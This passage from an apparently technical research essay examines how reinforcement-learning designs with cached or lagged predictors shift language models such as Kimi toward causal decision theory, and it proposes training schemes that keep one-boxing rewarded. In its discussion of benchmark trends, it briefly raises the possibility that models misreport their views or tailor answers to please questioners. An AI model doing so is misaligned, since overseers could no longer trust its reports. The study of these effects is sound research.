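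On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way. The net shift was about 32 per cent of the answers that had been purely evidential. The training prompts described only copies, but seven of the 24 answers were to questions about a predictor, so the change carried over to Newcomb's problem in its usual form. Only three were to questions about prisoner's dilemmas against copies.

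Kimi's stated views also depended on the wording. One benchmark question mentions a survey in which users of LessWrong, an online forum, favoured one-boxing by about nine to one. Kimi sided with causal decision theory on this question in about 12 per cent of samples before training and 25 per cent after. When the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said no in all 20 samples both before and after training. In its reasoning, it tended to agree with the forum that cooperating is rational, though it gave the opposite answer to the plain version of the question.

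Training might have changed these answers by reinforcing the arguments that led to defection. In a sample from the first step, Kimi starts with the argument that slashing the price is better whatever the other vendor does, then adds that an identical instance will reach the same conclusion, and holds the price. Rollouts that stopped at the first argument scored higher, so training made that argument more likely to determine the choice. One commenter's simpler explanation is that text about prisoner's dilemmas generally associates causal decision theory with defecting, so a model that learns to defect also favours the theory more.

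Defection alone doesn't show that a model reasons causally. The experimenters derive the same variance rule for evidential reasoners and note that an evidential reasoner with a uniform prior over its own p should also defect at these payoffs. Kimi's benchmark answers are better evidence that its reasoning changed, because many concern situations that were not in its training.

The experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They simplified the environment and designed the experiment to observe the effect with few resources. They think companies are very unlikely to train their products on prompts that mirror the dilemma so closely. More general training with several agents could exert a similar pressure. That pressure might be much weaker and noisier, but companies might also do far more of this training. The experimenters have no good estimate of the effect's size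 in practice, and they suggest that direct training on the desired views might easily override it.

### The opposite trend in more capable models

Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) found that models that did better on their benchmark's capability questions tended to favour evidential decision theory on its attitude questions. If reinforcement learning favours causal decision theory, one might instead expect the most heavily trained models to endorse causal decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reproduces the 2024 result with newer models. It also reports that both capability and agreement with evidential decision theory increase when a model does more computation before answering.

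"Evidential" may be the wrong name for these models' preferences. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that functional and evidential decision theory agreed, and it always chose the answer they recommended. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory agreed with causal decision theory instead, and it chose that answer 10 times. When the Kimi experimenters asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to name the correct theory, each named functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples.

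The benchmark can't easily separate these preferences. Its developers explain in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Anthropic model's system card, that evidential and functional decision theory give the same answer to almost every question. They also point out that some attitude questions measure other things. One question is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her learning program will produce an agent that leans toward causal decision theory. A model could answer no, which counts as the causal answer, just because it doesn't think the matter is worth a warning.

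Cooper and colleagues report that Fable 5 answers 98 per cent of the capability questions correctly, so these questions are now nearly too easy to distinguish between leading models. Answers to the attitude questions could still change, but they show what a model says it would choose when no reward is at stake. As one commenter on the Kimi post argued, models may also tailor their answers to please the questioner, and people who ask about functional decision theory tend to like it.

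Alex Mallen's 2026 essay *Reward-seekers will probably behave according to causal decision theory* gives the main argument for expecting causal behaviour. A reward-seeker is a model that chooses its actions to get a high reward in training. As Anthropic summarises the reasoning, many reinforcement learning algorithms select for actions that cause the policy to get high reward. If the prediction is stored, a model that takes one box because that choice is good evidence about an old copy gets K less than a rollout that takes both boxes with the same contents. Training then reinforces the two-box rollout, along with whatever reasoning produced its choice.

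One reader of the Kimi results saw a conflict between this argument and the benchmark trend. He suggested that training doesn't encourage causal behaviour in the leading models, that the effect on Kimi's stated views doesn't carry over to those models, or that they are learning to misreport their views. A developer of the benchmark offered a less alarming explanation, that AI companies are not yet doing much of the kind of multi-agent training that would produce the effect. She said that she and her colleagues had built the benchmark partly to detect any such shift.

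This reply seems plausible, because a task with one agent and a fixed answer does not favour one decision theory over another. A model's views on decision theory would then come mainly from its training text and other parts of its training. The Kimi experiment gives this explanation some support, since 70 steps on a narrow set of prompts were enough to shift the model's answers.

Mallen's conclusion need not hold if an overseer who favours evidential decision theory estimates the reward, as Oesterheld showed. Even a causal reasoner may one-box so that later boxes will be filled. Mallen's argument is strongest for an agent that cares only about the current episode and faces a prediction it can no longer change. A cached rollout creates this situation when each episode is a single round.

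### One cached prediction for a whole group

Many language-model training runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers the same prompt several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update reinforces that answer. The Kimi experiment used a variant that leaves out the division.

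The simplest way to use a stored predictor is to take one cached rollout for each prompt and use its choice to determine whether the box is full for the whole group. Suppose the cached rollout one-boxed, so the box is full, and 12 of the 16 new rollouts one-box and 4 two-box. Under the small payoffs, each one-boxing rollout earns 10 and each two-boxing rollout earns 15, so the average is 11.25. The advantages before division are −1.25 for one-boxing and +3.75 for two-boxing.

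If the cached rollout had two-boxed, the rewards would be 0 and 5, the average would be 1.25, and the advantages would still be −1.25 and +3.75. The shared prize cancels because it raises every reward in the group by the same amount, and the advantages depend only on differences within the group. The update would be the same whether the cached rollout was one update old or a thousand.

The standard deviation of these rewards is 2.17, so after division the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73. These figures don't depend on M or K. If a share q of the group one-boxes, the advantages are

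−√((1 − q)/q) for one-boxing and +√(q/(1 − q)) for two-boxing.

The classic payoffs therefore don't slow the drift toward two-boxing here, although they do under plain REINFORCE when the designer rescales rewards so that M counts as 1. At p = 0.99, the average update toward two-boxing is about 3,700 times as large as it would be under plain REINFORCE with those rescaled payoffs and the same learning rate.

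Rare two-boxing also gets a large boost. If only one rollout in 16 takes both boxes, its advantage is +3.87, while each of the others gets −0.26. When p is 0.99, about 85 per cent of groups contain no two-boxing and produce no update, because all their rewards are the same. The remaining groups all push toward two-boxing. A model that almost always one-boxes might therefore change little for some time and then move quickly.

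The designer could instead draw a separate cached rollout for each new rollout. Suppose the box is full for three-quarters of the one-boxers and three-quarters of the two-boxers. The average advantages before division are again −1.25 and +3.75 under the small payoffs, but the rewards now vary much more, because some boxes are full and others are empty. The table shows the average advantages after division.

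| Predictions | Payoffs | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole group | Small or classic | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| One for each rollout | Small | −0.26 | +0.77 |
| One for each rollout | Classic | −0.0006 | +0.0017 |

Separate predictions don't reverse the direction of learning, but under the classic payoffs they make most of each update noise, because the action reinforced in a particular group depends mostly on which rollouts happened to get full boxes.

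Variation in the prize hides the extra K less well as the old copy becomes more consistent. If the old copy one-boxes with probability 0.99, all 16 boxes are full in about 85 per cent of groups. In those groups the prize does not vary, so a single two-boxer gets the same advantage as it would with a shared prediction. Separate predictions therefore protect one-boxing least when the old copy almost always one-boxes.

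A commenter on the Kimi post pointed out that the prize cancels in the same way under live prediction, because p is the same for every rollout in the group. Another commenter suggested showing each instance a random string before the prediction, so that p could differ between strings. The learner might then learn that it earns more on strings where it tends to one-box. Someone replied that this fails if the model learns a separate p for each string, because two-boxing still earns more on every string. Group-relative scoring makes the suggestion even less likely to work, because it subtracts each prompt's average reward. If each string is part of its own prompt, this removes the differences between strings that the learner would need to learn from.

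### How old rollouts are in practice

Language-model training already produces stored behaviour of various ages. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) explains that generating text uses most of the resources in reinforcement learning, so many systems let some machines keep generating while others update the parameters. By the time a rollout reaches the learner, the model may have changed. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) measures this lag by the number of learner updates and describes training batches that contain rollouts from several policies.

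The age of the rollouts is partly a design choice. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) tests a rule that excludes rollouts more than k updates old, and finds that a larger k slows learning early in training. *DORA* (2026) describes a training system with a limit of three updates. Rollouts from the current policy solved 58.9 per cent of problems and those one update old solved 55.6 per cent, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. The model was improving by only about 0.11 percentage points per update at the time, so a lag of three updates could have lowered the solve rate by at most about 0.34 points.

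A predictor that reused such rollouts would therefore lag by a few updates. This lag may matter more than it seems to, because p can change faster than general ability. If Kimi's probability of cooperating had fallen evenly from 1 to 0 over 70 steps, it would have dropped 1.4 percentage points per step. A predictor three updates old would then overestimate p by about 0.043, which is worth 0.43 per round under the small payoffs, still much less than the 5 that two-boxing adds.

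A long rollout may continue through several updates, and some systems change the model's parameters while it is still generating text. The reasoning at the start may then come from an older policy than the choice at the end. This doesn't matter if the predictor uses the recorded choice, but if it loads a checkpoint, the experimenter has to choose which version to use.

Older rollouts also tend to be longer, because longer responses are more likely to finish after an update. In *DORA*, the median rollout that was one update old had 1,495 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), compared with 1,015 for current ones. This difference could bias a predictor that always uses the newest rollouts. If a model tends to one-box only after long reasoning, as Kimi did in the sample from the first step, the newest finished rollouts would overrepresent two-boxing. The predictor would then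 leave the box empty more often than it should given p, even if training had not changed p.

Like the predictor's rollouts, the rollouts used to train the learner can be out of date. Asynchronous systems often correct for this by multiplying each update by an importance ratio, the probability of the recorded action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. *FlashREINFORCE* stores the original probability with each rollout, because recalculating it later may give a different value.

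Suppose an old policy with p = 0.8 produced the rollouts and the current policy has p = 0.6. The ratio is 0.75 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, so one-boxing makes up 60 per cent of the rollouts after weighting. With independent predictions and the small payoffs, the expected update is again −1.2, the same as for fresh rollouts at p = 0.6. The correction makes the old actions represent the current policy, but it doesn't change what was in the boxes, so the agent gets no credit for the predictions its policy will bring about.

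## Update schedules and scoring rules that keep one-boxing rewarded

Correcting for the age of the agent's own rollouts still leaves two-boxing ahead by K. Shared draws and mixed predictions can close that gap by making the box's contents depend on the agent's actual choice. Reinforcing the predictor's sample or selecting among whole policies can close it by crediting a policy for the predictions it brings about. The conditions for all four designs are calculated from the payoffs, not taken from published results, and assume REINFORCE with one-round episodes unless stated otherwise.

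For the first two designs, the expected update to θ is p(1 − p) times the reward difference, which is the average reward for one-boxing minus the average reward for two-boxing. With independent draws, this difference is always −K.

### Shared draws

In a shared draw, the agent and the old copy use the same random number between 0 and 1, and each one-boxes if the number is below its own probability of one-boxing. Suppose the agent's probability, p, is 0.6 and the old copy's, p₀, is 0.9. Both one-box on numbers below 0.6, only the old copy one-boxes between 0.6 and 0.9, and both two-box above 0.9. The agent finds a full box every time it one-boxes, and also in three-quarters of the rounds in which it two-boxes. With the small payoffs, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 12.5 on average, so the update favours two-boxing by 2.5.

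The lead of one-boxing depends on which way the policy has moved since the last refresh:

M(1 − p₀)/(1 − p) − K if p has fallen, and Mp₀/p − K if p has risen.

One-boxing stays ahead until either its rate or the two-boxing rate has grown by a factor of M/K, which is 2 for the small payoffs and 1,000 for the classic ones. With the small payoffs, if the one-boxing rate p falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the two-boxing rate grows by a factor of 1.6 and one-boxing stays ahead by 1.25. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is the same size but quadruples the two-boxing rate, so one-boxing falls behind.

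Just after a refresh, p equals p₀, the two copies always agree, and one-boxing leads by M − K. The expected update then equals the true slope for live prediction. Starting from 0.1 with the small payoffs, p can climb to about 0.2 before the lead disappears. The next refresh lets it climb to about 0.4, the one after that to 0.8, and the next toward 1. Rare refreshes slow this learner but, on average, don't turn it toward two-boxing.

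A policy's average reward is Mp₀ + K(1 − p) whether or not the agent and the old copy share a random number, so the agent would still earn more this round by lowering p. When they share the number, REINFORCE raises p anyway, because the box tends to be full when the agent one-boxes and REINFORCE credits that reward to one-boxing. A learner that scores both actions against the same box, as Hedge does when it receives both payoffs, still scores two-boxing higher by K.

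Researchers already use this technique to compare language models with less noise. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) run two models on the same random seed, which takes no extra computation. They prove that if only two answers are possible, the probability that the models disagree equals the difference between the probabilities they give the same answer. If those are 0.9 and 0.6, the models disagree 30 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent with independent draws. The proof requires a sampler that would still pick the same answer if that answer became more likely. One such sampler is Gumbel-Max, which adds random noise to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total.

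A designer could even use rollouts already in the cache. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) both reuse the noise from one generation in a second one. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers noise that could have produced an existing text. The current agent could then choose using the noise behind a cached rollout, without the old copy having to run again.

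Long reasoning weakens the link between the copies. Once their texts differ by a word, the same noise applies to different continuations, and the final choices may be nearly unrelated. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found essentially no correlation between the scores of very different models, but for sufficiently similar models, sharing the noise cut the number of samples needed by up to 75 per cent. Suppose p = p₀, and the link holds in a share c of rounds while the choices are independent in the rest. One-boxing then earns cM − K more than two-boxing on average, so it comes out ahead if the link holds in more than half of rounds under the small payoffs, or more than 0.1 per cent under the classic ones.

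The design is also fragile when the old copy is almost certain to one-box. If p₀ is 0.99, then with the small payoffs p can fall only to 0.98 before the update starts to favour two-boxing, and a few noisy updates could push it that low. A refresh restores the lead, so the designer should refresh often. An old copy that always one-boxes doesn't protect against this, because the box is then full whatever the agent does.

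Cooper and colleagues study a related setting, games between programs that simulate each other. With shared randomness, their programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than that player could secure alone. They prove that without it, programs that rely on simulation can't reach all of these outcomes.

### Mixed predictions

A simpler option is to make some predictions match the agent's actual choice and take the rest from the cache. This is easy to arrange if the agent can't see inside the opaque box, since the environment can wait for the choice before filling it. Let q be the share of matching rounds. In the cached rounds both actions have the same chance of a full box, so one-boxing leads by

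qM − K,

and training reinforces it when q exceeds K/M. That is one half for the small payoffs and 0.001 for the classic ones.

With q = 0.6 and a cached copy that one-boxes with probability 0.2, one-boxing earns 6.8 on average and two-boxing earns 5.8. If the cached copy one-boxes with probability 0.9, one-boxing earns 9.6 and two-boxing earns 8.6. One-boxing leads by 1 in both cases, so the cached predictions can be of any age.

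A predictor with a fixed accuracy a for either action corresponds to q = 2a − 1. This is why the underwater robot's preference changed at an accuracy of 0.75, where q = 0.5. Bell and colleagues note that such a predictor turns Newcomb's problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, for which standard learners work. The threshold for Aryal and colleagues' agent has the same form, although their predictor reads the policy instead of the action.

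Group-relative scoring can raise the threshold for q. Suppose the designer makes all 16 rollouts of a prompt matching or all 16 cached, with one cached prediction per group. GRPO's advantages then don't depend on M or K, so a matching group pushes toward one-boxing exactly as hard as a cached group with the same choices pushes toward two-boxing. As a result, q must exceed one half even under the classic payoffs. The designer can avoid this by deciding separately for each rollout whether its prediction matches.

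The design fails if the agent can tell the two kinds of round apart. It can then learn to one-box in matching rounds and two-box in cached ones, where two-boxing always earns K more. Timing might reveal the difference, for example if the environment loads a cached prediction before the agent starts. A pause after the choice in a matching round is harmless unless it correlates with something the agent can observe before choosing.

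Even an imperfect clue may lead training to favour two-boxing. This happens if the share of matching rounds among rounds with that clue is below K/M. With the small payoffs and q = 0.6, the clue must be more than 1.5 times as common in cached rounds as in matching rounds. With the classic payoffs and q = 0.5, it must be more than 999 times as common, so a large prize makes the design much more robust.

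One-boxing is also weaker evidence of how the agent reasons here, because the agent's choice causes the prize in a matching round. A causal reasoner that knows q one-boxes whenever q exceeds K/M, and so does an evidential reasoner that learns nothing from the cached prediction.

A designer who tells a language model the value of q should keep that value well away from the threshold. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of models reasoning about a prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar the other player is to them. At 50 per cent similarity, Kimi K2.6 calculated that cooperating and defecting had the same expected payoff, as one-boxing and two-boxing do at q = 0.5 under the small payoffs. It cooperated in one sample, to make mutual cooperation possible, and defected in another, because defecting was safer if the stated similarity was slightly wrong. GPT-5.4-mini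 defected even at 100 per cent similarity, reasoning that defecting has a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

### Credit for the predictor's sample

REINFORCE normally reinforces only the action the agent took. But under live prediction the policy produces two samples each round, the agent's choice and the predictor's sample, and the reward depends on both. An update that reinforces both samples follows the true gradient.

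When there is no lag, a simple scoring rule is enough. The designer can arrange a group of rollouts in a circle, let each rollout's choice determine whether the next one's box is filled, and add any prize in that box to the score of the rollout whose choice put it there. One-boxing then adds M to a rollout's own score and two-boxing adds K, so one-boxing scores M − K more.

The designer also has to correct for the age of a cached rollout. To do this, the designer weights the whole update by the importance ratio that asynchronous systems use, but computes it for the cached choice instead of the agent's own action.

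Take the small payoffs, p₀ = 0.2 and p = 0.6. A cached one-boxing choice has weight 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a cached two-boxing choice has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The agent averages 12 when the cached choice filled the box and 2 when it didn't. Crediting the cached choice therefore contributes

0.2 × 3 × 12 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 2.4.

The agent's own action contributes −1.2 as before, so the total is +1.2. In general, the cached choice contributes M · p(1 − p) and the agent's action contributes −K · p(1 − p). Their sum is (M − K) · p(1 − p), so the update recovers the slope of M − K in p that REINFORCE misses.

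To compute the weight, the designer only needs the current policy's probability for a rollout that already exists. The agent does not have to run again, so the regress does not return. The old copy can stay frozen. A frozen copy that one-boxed half the time would be ideal, because the weights could never exceed 2.

Reweighting cached rollouts is unreliable when the old copy was nearly certain of its choice. If the old copy one-boxed with probability p₀ = 0.01 and the current agent does so with probability p = 0.5, a cached one-boxing choice has weight 0.5/0.01 = 50 but appears in only about one rollout in a hundred. By the usual effective-sample-size measure, 1,000 cached rollouts are equivalent to about 40 fresh ones. About 37 per cent of batches of 100 contain no one-boxing choices, and the average update in those batches is about −1.26 under the small payoffs, although the correct value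 is +1.25.

A common remedy is to cap the weights, but that can reverse the direction of learning. With a cap of 2, the expected update in this example is −1.15. If the old copy never one-boxed, reweighting can't help, because there are no one-boxing choices to reweight.

The problem is worse for language models because the probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1 per cent more likely than the old policy did, the weight is about 21,000. This design therefore suits short answers or recent checkpoints.

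Reweighting helps only if the designer also reinforces the predictor's sample. Rank and colleagues weight stored samples by how often the new policy would visit each situation and action, relative to the old policy. But they use the weights to find the best response to the environment that produced the samples. In Newcomb's problem, that best response is still two-boxing.

Basu and colleagues' method is closer, because its gradient includes the policy's effect on rewards and transitions. In their simulations, it earned substantially more reward than Rank and colleagues' retraining algorithm, though that algorithm ended up as close or closer to stable behaviour. The convergence guarantee for Basu and colleagues' method is loose. It allows a shortfall of 1/(1 − γ) plus a small error, and no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

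Another way to give a policy credit for the predictions made about it is to learn the value of policies directly. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) train a network on pairs of policies and their returns. The network receives a "fingerprint" of each policy, which is the policy's outputs on a set of learned test inputs. The designer can then improve a policy by following the network's gradient, without collecting new data. Bell and colleagues suggest that this approach avoids the difficulties of action values in principle, but leave open how practical it is.

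In Newcomb's problem the fingerprint could simply be p. The network would learn the value 5 + 5p, which favours one-boxing, if it were trained on policies whose predictor had caught up, such as p = 0.2 earning 6 and p = 0.8 earning 9. In the earlier example, the predictor lagged because the old copy stayed at 0.9, and the average reward rose from 9.5 to 11 as p fell from 0.9 to 0.6. A network that received only the current p would learn from such data that two-boxing earns more. If it also received the old copy's probability, p₀, it could learn the formula 10p₀ + 5(1 − p), and the designer could then set p₀ equal to p before taking the gradient.

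The network may also be unreliable for policies unlike those it learned from. In a test with two states and 40 random policies, Harb and colleagues found that the learned gradient closely matched the exact one, with a few differences near the edges of the policy space. The policy of always one-boxing lies on such an edge. Harb and colleagues recommend limiting the number of gradient steps and checking now and then that real performance is still improving.

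### Selection among whole policies

The last design needs neither weights nor a model of the predictor. It lets each policy play for a window of W rounds, compares total rewards, and keeps the winner. Suppose an always-one-boxing policy and an always-two-boxing policy each face a predictor with a lag of L rounds. Earlier behaviour fills the first L boxes, equally for both. After that, the one-boxer earns M per round from its own predictions, while the two-boxer earns K in every round of the window. The one-boxer wins if

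M(W − L) > KW, or L/W < 1 − K/M.

This is equivalent to the earlier condition on trial length. With the small payoffs, a lag of 100 and a window of 250, the one-boxer finishes 250 ahead in total. If the window is 150 instead, it finishes 250 behind.

A moving average needs a similar calculation, because each policy affects the predictions gradually. With β = 0.1 and the small payoffs, the one-boxer wins if the window has at least 17 rounds, slightly fewer than the 20 needed with a fixed lag of ten, because some of a policy's behaviour affects the predictions immediately.

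The designer can relax the condition by leaving the first L rounds out of the score. Every scored box then depends on the policy under test, and always one-boxing beats always two-boxing for any window longer than the lag. This also avoids penalising a one-boxer for empty boxes it inherits from a two-boxer. A planning agent could still two-box in the last L rounds of a window, as it could in any run with a known end, so the designer should hide or randomise the end.

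Learning inside the window can undo the selection. In the earlier example with the small payoffs, REINFORCE reduced p from 0.9 to 0.6 in about 233 rounds. A lag of 100 requires a window of more than 200 rounds, so the agent one-boxes much less often by the time selection acts. The designer can prevent this by keeping the parameters fixed within each window, but this allows fewer updates.

Each policy also needs its own predictor record. If N policies share one log and the predictor samples from all of it, a policy that one-boxes raises every policy's chance of a full box by the same amount but gives up K, so it ranks below the two-boxers. Context swapping has a similar effect, which is why it suppressed one-boxing in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Even if the designer scores policies by absolute reward, switching to one-boxing raises a policy's reward only if M/N exceeds K. That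 limits a log to fewer than 1,000 policies with the classic payoffs and to one with the small payoffs.

Sampling noise is manageable if the policies differ enough. For p = 0.8 and p = 0.2 under the small payoffs, the difference in average reward is twice its standard error after about 18 scored rounds per policy. Selection takes a lot of compute when the policies are similar, such as p = 0.6 and p = 0.7, or when a large model has to play many rounds for a single comparison.

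### Which choice training reinforces

The table compares the designs with ordinary learners. It assumes the proportional rule, independent draws except where noted, and enough rounds for averages to matter more than noise. The first row also covers Hedge, repeated retraining and other methods that seek stable policies, but not learners that never settle, such as the ε-greedy learner that stayed near one-boxing. In the second row, a Q-learner needs a memory of its past actions.

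| Learner or design | Live prediction | Lagged prediction | Average of past behaviour | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action credit, one-round rewards | Two-boxing | Two-boxing | Two-boxing | Two-boxing |
| Per-action credit, discounted later rewards | Two-boxing | Log: one-boxing if γ^L > K/M. Checkpoint: two-boxing | Log: one-boxing if the discounted weights add up to more than K/M. Checkpoints: two-boxing | Two-boxing |
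| Shared draws | One-boxing | One-boxing until either choice's rate has grown by M/K since the refresh | One-boxing until either rate exceeds its past average by a factor of M/K | One-boxing until either rate exceeds the frozen copy's by a factor of M/K |
| Mixed predictions | One-boxing if q > K/M | One-boxing if q > K/M | One-boxing if q > K/M | One-boxing if q > K/M |
| Credit for the predictor's sample | One-boxing | One-boxing if the old copy made both choices | One-boxing if each stored policy made both choices | One-boxing if the frozen copy makes both choices |
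| Selection among whole policies | One-boxing | One-boxing if L/W < 1 − K/M | One-boxing if the window is long compared with the average age of the information | Two-boxing |
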